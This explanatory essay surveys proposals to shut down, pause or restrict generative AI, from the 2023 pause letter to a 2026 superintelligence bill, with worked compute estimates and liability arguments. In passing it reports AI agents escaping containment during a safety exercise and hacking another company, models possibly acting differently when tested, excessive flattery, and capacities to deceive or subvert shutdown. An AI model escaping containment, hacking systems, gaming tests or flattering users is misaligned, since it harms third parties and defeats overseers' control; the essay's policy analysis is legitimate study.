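# Calls to Shut Down Generative AI and Halt Its Research: The Arguments, the Costs and Partial Restriction

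## What would be shut down, and who has asked for it

Generative AI models produce text, images, code, audio or actions in response to a request. The best known are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can draft a contract and find a bug in a program, though it wasn't built specifically for either task. A narrow system does one task or a few related ones, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. People use general-purpose models in chat assistants, search engines, office software and programming tools. Businesses also run them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

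Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked governments or companies to stop some part of generative AI or its research. Some want to delete the models people use today, while others would keep those models and block their successors. The reasons for blocking new models often don't justify deleting existing ones. The practical effect of each demand depends on how a developer makes a model and where the finished model ends up.

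### From training to use

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, software feeds the network a passage of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network predicts text well. Developers call this stage pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers and problems with checkable solutions. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Image generators are usually trained to remove noise from pictures instead, but they too end up as a file of weights.

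Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can edit them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. The paper, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, contains a draft treaty to halt the technology's advance. A developer can't remove one ability from a model by deleting a line of code. The usual remedies are more training, or filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

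The standard measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the finished model, or inference, changes no weights and costs roughly two operations per weight for each token. A 500-token answer from this model comes to about 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the model would have to write some 60 billion of them before its use had consumed as much computing as its training. That gap is why a government can forbid large training runs and, at least on paper, leave everyday use alone.

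At two bytes per weight, the same model fills 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can end the service at any moment, as Anthropic did with its Fable 5 model in June 2026. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the US government barred foreign nationals from the model three days after its release, and the company shut off access for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

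An open-weight model can't be switched off this way, because its developer posts the file for anyone to download, run and modify, and from then on controls only its own copy. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Both Lost Control of Their AI in July*, the newsletter writer Rachelandthecity (2026) describes keeping several such models on a Windows gaming PC, where they run without a data center. So it matters whether a campaigner asks for withdrawal, which ends access to a deployed model but may leave its weights in existence, or for destruction, which deletes every known copy of the weights. The developer of a closed model can do either alone, but the developer of an open-weight model would need the cooperation of others who hold copies.

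### Four demands

Suppose a company called Halden sells access to a closed model, Marlin, which it trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A hospital uses Marlin to draft discharge letters, and an insurer uses it to decide claims. Halden has also published a smaller open-weight version, Marlin Mini, and is halfway through training Marlin 2.

The harshest demand is to withdraw or destroy existing general-purpose models. In an undated proposal, the civil-resistance group Stop AI says governments should destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and permanently ban new ones. They would start with any neural network that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Halden would have to erase Marlin, abandon Marlin 2 and then close, because the group also wants to disband companies devoted solely to such models. The hospital would go back to writing its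 own letters. Copies of Marlin Mini would remain on other people's computers until someone found them. If the government ordered only a withdrawal, Halden would end the service but keep the weights secure, and could restart it later.

Stop AI also proposes a far lower cap, 10¹² FLOP, which it compares to the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The comparison confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations it performs. One Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, performs nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would reach the cap in about a thousandth of a second. Taken literally, the cap would prohibit almost every neural network in use, including narrow ones. In a single sentence, the group asks for a slow phase-out to prevent "infrastructure collapse" and says it prefers a swift one.

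A research halt would ban work that makes general-purpose models more capable, whether or not anyone trains a large one. Marlin could stay in use, so Halden could go on serving the hospital, but its researchers could no longer try out a more efficient network design, even on a model small enough for a laptop. Halden also couldn't train Marlin 2, since hardly anyone who wants to ban the research would permit the training run. Scher and colleagues included a research ban in their draft treaty with some reluctance, because they expect a limit on computing power alone to become less effective over time. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Scher and colleagues would exempt work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

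Under a freeze, developers stop training or releasing new models and existing ones stay in use. Halden drops Marlin 2 but keeps its laboratory and its customers. A good deal then hangs on what counts as new training, and here the draft treaty is specific:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption for something like medical technology.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
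- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Marlin's training used thirty times the upper limit, but the model would stay in service because the limit applies only to new training. Halden could train it further with at most 10²³ FLOP, one three-hundredth of the original run. That is plenty to teach Marlin the hospital's house style and, Scher and colleagues hope, too little to make it much more capable. They would apply the same ceiling to open-weight models. By their count, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they concede that nobody can feasibly prevent the use of those whose weights are public. Marlin's users would notice little at first. Later, they would find that it had stopped improving, and its knowledge of the world would be out of date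 unless Halden kept it current with small updates or web search.

The mildest demand leaves both Marlin and Marlin 2 alone and restricts what people may do with them. If a legislature barred AI from deciding insurance claims, Halden would rewrite its terms of service and block such requests, the insurer would need human claims staff again, and the hospital would carry on as before. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 calls for governments to agree on limits of this general kind that would bind all providers of advanced AI. Campaigners can combine demands. Stop AI also wants to outlaw the use of AI in mass surveillance and all AI-generated images, video, audio and text.

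### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

A temporary freeze was the first of these demands to draw wide attention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported a week later, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, that more than 1,100 people had signed. They included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern neural-network research. The count eventually reached 31,810. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause, and for a government moratorium if the companies would not agree to pause. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the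 six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market, so ChatGPT would have remained available. The letter did not define "more powerful", but the institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs that used more than a set amount of computation. Thresholds in FLOP have since become the usual way to draft such limits.

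The letter met objections at once. Kahn quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, who called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and thought it impossible to carry out without government enforcement. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton suspected that it would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Events supported Ng's point about enforcement, as governments imposed no moratorium and the companies kept training. Six months later, the letter's organizer, the physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the companies to stop, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" among them. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* says the letter had no impact on the industry's pace.

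The institute's next large campaign was against superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that on 22 October 2025 the institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. Senator Bernie Sanders's March draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress had passed safeguards. It would slow new models by limiting the buildings that house the chips, but would leave existing models running.

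On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that some of their AI systems had hacked into other companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. A week later, the news digest AInauten listed a column by the journalist Garrison Lovely under the headline "We have started losing control of AI. It’s time to shut it down".

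Some of the companies' own leaders also wanted to slow down, though their proposals were much weaker than a freeze. *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) linked this change to the incidents and to a high-profile resignation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed government-backed coordination between companies and permanent access for outside safety evaluators (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI supported "pacing" but said that progress would remain rapid. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. In early October, *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) noted that the White House also showed little interest in new regulation.

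The table below compares the main proposals. Its entry for the September bill is based on *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar. The summary's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so it may cover models already on sale.

| Who | Date | Existing models | New models | What would end the restriction |
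|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | March 2023 | Stay in use | No training beyond GPT-4 | Time: six months or more |
| Stop AI | Undated | Destruction at GPT-4 level and above | Permanent ban | Nothing |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | September 2025 | Stay in use, within agreed limits | Same limits | No end foreseen |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | No demand | Ban on superintelligence only | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
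| Scher and colleagues | 2025 | Stay in use; no large modifications | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research ban | A proven science of AI safety, controls on misuse and a monitored global project |
| Sanders, data center draft in the U.S. Senate | March 2026 | Stay in use | No direct limit; no new data centers | Safeguards passed into law |
| Sanders and Casar | September 2026 | Destruction of any that meet the definition of superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence; pause on other advanced AI | For the pause, a working regulator with rules; for the ban, nothing |
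| Amodei's plan, in ABC News | September 2026 | Stay in use | Slower development under outside evaluation | No fixed condition |

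## The case for shutting systems down before control is lost

Most campaigners who fear a loss of control over AI want to stop development of the next models. Stop AI also wants governments to destroy the ones people use now. Both demands stem from the worry that a sufficiently capable AI could pursue goals nobody gave it, and that people could then neither correct it nor turn it off. "Alignment" is researchers' term for the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

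The best-known statement of this worry is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023 as a response to the pause letter. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. His article calls for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky would cap the computing power anyone may use for training and lower the cap as training methods improve. He would track every graphics chip sold, shut down all large clusters of them, and bomb a rogue data center if a country outside the agreement built one. He might spare AI trained only on biology, but would drop that exception if it complicated matters.

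Yudkowsky called for closing the large computing clusters, but not for deleting GPT-4. Closing them would still shrink the services people use, because companies run popular models on the same kind of chip they use for training. Small sites could go on serving some customers, since a single copy of a 200-gigabyte model needs only a handful of chips. The call to "shut it down" in the headline of Garrison Lovely's September 2026 column could refer to the deployed models or only to further development.

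The case for removing existing models runs as follows:

1. Developers can't verify what their models will do.
2. The models' abilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of them.
3. A loss of control could be permanent.
4. Existing models help people build more dangerous successors.
5. So governments must remove existing models as well as stop new ones.

The first three claims are mainly reasons not to build stronger models. Unless today's models could themselves escape control, the case for shutting them down as well depends on the fourth claim.

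### What testing can't establish

Stop AI argues that nobody should build an AI smarter than people, because no experiment could prove that it will never want something that leads to human extinction. No experiment could prove that a bridge will never fall either, but engineers trust a bridge because they understand why it stands and can calculate how it will behave under loads they haven't tried. Developers have no comparable theory of a model with billions of weights, so they have to rely much more heavily on trials.

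A model can pass many tests and still fail often in use. If Halden's model Marlin passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million clean tests, the rate could still be about three in a million, which would mean 300 failures a day if Marlin handles 100 million requests a day. The rule also holds only if the tests resemble real requests and Marlin doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test.

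A clean service record adds little evidence of safety. If Marlin has run for two years without a catastrophe, the same rule excludes only rates above 3/2, or one and a half catastrophes a year. To show from the record alone that the rate is below one a century, Halden would need 300 years without a catastrophe.

A better reason for confidence in an existing model is that it may be too weak to take over. If Marlin can't copy itself to other servers, evade monitoring or resist a shutdown, it can't seize control, whatever it would do given the chance. Developers can test for these abilities more easily than for intentions. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, and it no longer applies to a successor that has the abilities. It already looks weaker because Axios reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company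 Hugging Face. Sanders' office says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

### Whether understanding is falling behind

AI took more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe, even just safe enough not to kill everyone, could easily take another 30. That figure is a guess, because the time spent on one research problem is little guide to the time another will take, and AI itself may speed up the work. But people inside the companies also think that safety work is behind. *They Deleted the Brake* (Andreasen, 2026) collects several of their statements from a single week in September. Evan Hubinger, who runs alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on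 track to get one. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

Garzón (2026), in *Have we lost control over AI?*, finds it odd that the people warning of the danger have the greatest financial incentive to keep building. He notes that AI companies' share prices have risen spectacularly through years of such warnings. His suspicion is fair to executives, who may gain when investors believe their product is immensely powerful. It fits Coxon less well, since he gave up his job. It also doesn't easily explain the current employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that one of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity"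 the most likely outcome of the present path.

Hubinger's sincerity doesn't make his 10 percent forecast accurate, and nobody can check it. His remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because he is describing his own department's work. It is a strong reason not to build superintelligence yet, but it is much less relevant to Marlin.

In one respect, the gap in understanding is a reason to keep existing models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing close to a general-purpose model to study, and much of their work was theory or small experiments. If governments erased every such model, they would slow the research meant to close the gap. They could avoid this by withdrawing the models from the public and keeping the weights in secure laboratories. Stop AI would probably see no point in that, because it considers the control problem impossible to solve. It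 wants a new federal agency to oversee AI and would require every member to share that belief, which would make it hard for the agency to recognize evidence that the belief is wrong.

### One chance to get it right

Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky argues that the first serious failure with superhuman AI would kill the people who needed to learn from it. Stop AI likewise concludes that it is safer to expect human-level AI too soon than too late. If five years pass without it, "that is fine", but if it arrives before most people expect it, the mistake may be irreversible.

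The rule leaves out what people lose by stopping, such as treatments that arrive later or never. A fuller version would be to act when

Δp × L > C,

where Δp is the amount by which an action lowers the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the action, including any new dangers it creates. Each action needs its own Δp. Imagine that a freeze on new models would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 2 percent, and that destroying the old models as well would cut it to 1.9 percent. The freeze is worth eight percentage points and the destruction a tenth of a point. A tenth of a point still matters when the loss is everyone alive: one thousandth of 8 billion people is 8 million expected deaths. So a campaigner can consistently ask for both. But anyone who gives the full 10 percent as the reason to destroy existing models has overstated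 the benefit a hundredfold.

Enforcing a ban can also create catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky argues that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. When extracts from *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that this made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 percent. The commenter put it below 20 percent and called the plan "absolutely insane" at that level. The objection applies to enforcing a ban by military force, but not to the US government ordering an American company to shut down its own model.

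Some AI failures would be serious but recoverable. Andreasen reports an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that within about six months a swarm of AI agents could seize the open internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because six months is so short, the models involved would probably already be in use or close to release. That makes the botnet more relevant to the case for withdrawing models than extinction by a later superintelligence.

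### From the next model to the present one

If a successor to Marlin would be dangerous, the obvious response is to avoid building it. Campaigners need a further reason to stop the hospital from using Marlin itself for discharge letters.

Stop AI draws its line at GPT-4 because a model with GPT-4's range of abilities can learn tasks nobody programmed it to do, and AI research might be among them. A model better at AI research than the best human expert could design a stronger model, which could then design a stronger one still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Stop AI regards its start as the point of no return. As evidence that this point was close, the group reported that AI already matched the median human expert on AI research tasks and that OpenAI's o3 ranked 175th in the world among programmers. Those figures are about two years old, and models have improved greatly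 since.

The figures also describe only the best systems of their day. Nobody has automated AI research with GPT-4, which Stop AI condemns for what a general-purpose model could do "in principle". The worry about self-improvement is a reason to remove the models that now do substantial research work, but it gives little reason to destroy weaker ones.

Governments could let people keep using even the strongest models for everything except AI research, but this milder rule would be hard to enforce because much of AI research looks like ordinary programming. Halden would block requests to design or train neural networks, and the hospital's work would not be affected. But a request to make a matrix multiplication run faster might come from a video game studio or from a rival laboratory, and Halden's own researchers could bypass the filter. If governments can't tell what people are using a model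 for, removing it is the simpler rule.

This is probably the best argument for withdrawal, but its strength depends on how well governments can enforce both the withdrawal and the ban on research. If they stop nearly all large training runs and the research behind them, Marlin has few successors to help build, so withdrawing it adds little. If they can't find secret laboratories, they may not find secret copies of Marlin either. Withdrawal adds the most when some research evades the ban but most copies of Marlin are shut down. That could well be the case for closed models, whose developers are few and easy to identify.

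Campaigners also argue that revenue from current models funds the development of new ones. The sums are large. Andreasen puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion after it raised $65 billion in May. If a freeze holds, Halden can't spend its income on Marlin 2, but it can spend it on lobbying to end the freeze, on researchers who are ready to resume work, and on more chips.

The chips are the most serious of these. Suppose Halden serves its customers from 10,000 H100s, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and suppose training runs at 40 percent of that. Marlin's original 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then take

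3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 7.5 million seconds,

or about three months. With 100,000 chips it would take nine days. A freeze that leaves popular services running therefore leaves their owners able to break it quickly. Yudkowsky's demand to close the large clusters deals with this problem. Destroying the weights doesn't, because a company that kept its chips and training data could make another Marlin. Without control of the hardware, destruction buys weeks or months.

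It is also hard to know which model is the dangerous one. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an online petition, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the point that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This partly applies to existing models too. Users give them new tools, write better instructions and train them further, so a model that seemed harmless at release may not remain so. That justifies a margin of safety and a working off switch, but it doesn't determine how wide the margin should be. Someone uncertain enough could set the limit at GPT-4, at GPT-3 or at Stop AI's far lower cap of 10¹² FLOP.

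The historical precedent that some campaigners prefer supports a freeze rather than a shutdown. TIME's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), which argues for a ban on superintelligence, presents the stabilizing ozone hole as proof that the world can act together against an existential threat. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out production of the chemicals that destroy ozone, but it let people keep their old refrigerators even though these contained the chemicals. There is a stronger case for keeping a model in use if it is dangerous only because of what it helps people build.

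### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. They accept the loss-of-control argument and want any superintelligence destroyed, but they propose a pause followed by licensing for most advanced AI.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent and would cover development and deployment. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary also covered systems that match human performance, so the September text looks narrower, though lawyers could still argue about whether it covers models now on sale.

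The pause would apply to advanced AI systems, which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan gives no deadline for either. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

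For Halden, this would mean stopping work on Marlin 2. Marlin, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, also counts as advanced, but the hospital could keep using it during a pause in development. Halden would later need a charter to go on selling Marlin.

The new department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar, it would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. Since nobody can delete an ability from a file of weights, the company would have to retrain the model and then convince the department that the ability was gone and not just hidden. If it couldn't, it might have to withdraw the model.

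A less prominent part of the bill may pose a greater threat to existing models. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan, working from the section-by-section summary, describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because many chatbots can deceive a person if instructed to, so a literal ban on that capacity could remove far more existing models than the ban on superintelligence would. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

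Individuals who break or evade the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a common name for forced dissolution. The United States would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence and would use export controls to keep others from building it.

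The sponsors want a law because they don't trust the companies to stop themselves. Sanders' office points out that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could no longer make it safe, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Anthropic then deleted its promise in February 2026, according to Andreasen. A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, so its promise to stop is least reliable when stopping would hurt it most.

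Governments have the same problem with one another. Some people in the industry told Casar that they oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti), but the bill would start the American pause immediately and leave the treaty for later. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

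The bill had no number when its sponsors announced it, and Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it lapses, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

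## The case for withdrawing generative AI as a harmful product

Other critics would take Marlin off the market even if nobody ever built Marlin 2. They object to what generative AI does now, or to how companies make it, so their case doesn't depend on predicting superintelligence. Some want a recall, some want the public to stop using the products, and a few want to take apart the data centers that run them.

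### Recall, refusal and dismantling

A month after the pause letter, Sutcliffe (2023), writing for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, argued that its signatories had asked for the wrong thing. She considered ChatGPT and its rivals faulty products that should never have gone on sale, and called for "an immediate product recall". Companies would take their models down until they could prove them safe, while a global coalition of citizens, civil-society groups, academics, regulators, politicians and businesses agreed on acceptable trade-offs and how to achieve them. She did not specify what test a model would have to pass before it could return.

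Her proposal is almost the opposite of a freeze. The hospital loses Marlin, but Halden keeps the weights and can go on training Marlin 2 in its laboratory as long as it doesn't sell the model. A recall would therefore have done little about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, since they escaped from an internal exercise.

Sutcliffe expected the recall to be cheap because three companies would have to take down software that was making them no money, whereas Toyota had spent $3.2 billion recalling 8.1 million cars. The comparison was fair in April 2023 but no longer holds, because the companies now earn a lot of revenue from their models and many customers have built their work around them.

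In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) worries about engineered pathogens, wars that start from AI-written disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He doesn't worry much about extinction, because people live all over the world and would fight back. He thinks the problem is that the machines are too unreliable for the power people are giving them, not that they are too smart. He wants to pause the building, or at least the deployment, of what he calls "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people can't trust, and to keep it off the internet. Alignment researchers use "corrigible" more narrowly, for a system that lets people correct it or turn it off. Marcus opposes a permanent ban, even on superintelligence, and would lift the pause once the companies had put things right. The boycott is his last resort, because he has lost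 faith in the government since he testified to the US Senate in 2023.

Marcus also wants determinism to be the central aim of AI research. He points out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. But determinism only means that a program gives the same output for the same input. Halden could make Marlin nearly deterministic today by always selecting the most probable next word, and Marlin would then produce the same false reference every time. A route planner is safe mainly because it can do so little, and has no way to send commands to someone else's server. Marcus's comparison therefore supports cutting models off from the internet much better than it supports determinism.

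Some people have already stopped using the products. *Why I'm against the use of generative AI altogether*, by the blogger andibartz, gives 21 reasons for doing so, starting with the damage to users' critical thinking. Refusal may protect the person who refuses, but it hardly affects Halden. If Marlin costs $20 a month, Halden loses $240 a year when a subscriber leaves. A hospital group that cancels a $2.4 million contract takes away as much revenue as 10,000 subscribers. People on the free version may save Halden money by leaving, since every answer costs money to produce. An effective boycott would therefore need employers, universities and public bodies to take part. The programmer Alice Cecile shares much of the critics' anger in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026), but thinks that people "cannot boycott it out of existence". Open-weight models support that view, because people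 could still run them after the developers had lost every customer.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, also favor refusal in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text, and "AI" as a marketing term that makes unrelated kinds of automation look like one unstoppable advance. They urge readers to ask what a product automates and who gains from it, to mock inflated claims, and to support workers who bargain over its use. They also want governments to enforce existing law and demand more openness about training data. These measures would not take the products off the market, since a union that keeps an AI product out of a hospital can't stop an insurer from using it.

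Bender and Hanna dismiss warnings of extinction as another form of hype, so they have little in common with Stop AI except that both dislike the products. Their account of how chatbots work is a good explanation of why models make things up, but a poor guide to what models can do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to find and exploit real weaknesses in software, and they couldn't have got in just by producing plausible-sounding text.

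Dan McQuillan, of Goldsmiths, University of London, wants to dismantle much more than generative AI. In *Resisting AI* (2022) and his later writing on "decomputing", he argues that large-scale AI extends the cruelty of existing bureaucracies and uses up energy and land for the benefit of a few companies. He would reduce society's dependence on large-scale computing and let councils of workers and local people decide which technology they need. Better accuracy wouldn't resolve his objection, because if the insurer uses Marlin to turn down sick people's claims, a more efficient Marlin could make matters worse. His position is closest to Yudkowsky's demand to close the large computing clusters, though his reasons are quite different.

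### What makes a product defective

"Faulty product" has a fairly definite meaning in law. American courts generally recognize a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its design; a design defect, where every item is more dangerous than it should be; and a failure to warn. Copies of Marlin are identical, so a critic would have to argue that its design or its warnings are defective.

In many American courts, a plaintiff who alleges a design defect must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. This requirement is a problem for advocates of recall, because developers can make a model fabricate less often, but nobody has a model as versatile as Marlin that never fabricates. Without an alternative, the plaintiff has to argue that the product is so dangerous and so nearly useless that nobody should sell it, as in the textbook example of an exploding cigar.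 Marlin's usefulness in writing discharge letters would probably be enough to defeat that argument.

California also lets some plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A court case invented by AI would have surprised most users in 2022. It surprises fewer now, so the fault has become harder to sue over under this test as more people have learned of it.

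A chatbot may not legally count as a product, because it delivers words, and courts have usually refused to treat the ideas in a book as a defect. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose teenage son had killed himself sue the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The European Union's new product liability directive explicitly includes software, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

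Sutcliffe wants the companies to bear the burden of proof. Who bears this burden under existing law varies by product. A drugmaker must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. An American carmaker certifies its own cars, and the regulator must later establish any defect. Someone who sues over an injury normally has to prove the defect, although in California a maker may have to justify its design once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. The new European directive lets courts presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove one and a defect is at least likely.

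There is a reasonable case for treating general-purpose models more like medicines, because buyers can't judge the risk, the maker has most of the evidence, and one bad design reaches millions of people at once. But drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks for a stated illness, and they don't require proof that it never harms anyone. Halden sells Marlin for any use the customer chooses, so there is no stated use for which to make that comparison.

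Even a defective product can sometimes stay on the market. Safety engineers first try to design a hazard out, then to guard against it, and rely on a warning only for the remaining risk. A warning works if the user can act on it. "Marlin can make mistakes" helps a doctor who knows the patient, but not a teenager in crisis. Withdrawal makes most sense when the danger is severe, a warning won't prevent it and no fix is ready.

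In the car recalls that Sutcliffe cites, manufacturers mostly repaired the cars and owners kept them. Toyota altered pedals and replaced floor mats, and in Europe Volkswagen mainly updated its engines' software. A closed model is much easier to change than a car, because the developer can update it for every customer overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of its release because it flattered users excessively, and restored the previous version. Confirming that a repair has worked is harder. A mechanic can see that a pedal no longer catches on the mat, but Halden can only retrain Marlin, test it again and hope that the tests resemble real use.

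### One model, thousands of uses

The usual reply to critics is that a specific harm needs a specific rule. The harms listed in October 2026 in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) show how well this works and where it doesn't. They include fake pornography of real people, phishing, disinformation, government influence over chatbots, surveillance, unpaid use of writers' and artists' work, and a wave of hacks.

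A law against making sexual images of people without their consent applies whichever model the offender used, and it doesn't affect the hospital. Phishing is already a crime, and criminals could switch to open-weight models if Halden withdrew Marlin. Money can settle some disputes over training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. Regulators sometimes order companies to delete models trained on improperly obtained data, so withdrawal can also be a remedy in these disputes. For most of the listed harms, though, recalling the leading models would be too broad and too easy to get around.

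Specific rules also preserve the benefits of a model that can cause harm. Drugmakers withdrew thalidomide in the early 1960s because it caused severe birth defects. In 1998 American regulators approved it for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The drug was still just as dangerous to a fetus, but regulators could distinguish a use that justified the risk from those that didn't.

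Critics answer that models fabricate in ordinary use, whatever the task. A model produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones, by predicting what is likely to come next, so fabrications can appear in a discharge letter, a legal brief or a child's homework. No list of prohibited uses would remove the problem. The critics are right, but fabrication does more damage in some uses than in others.

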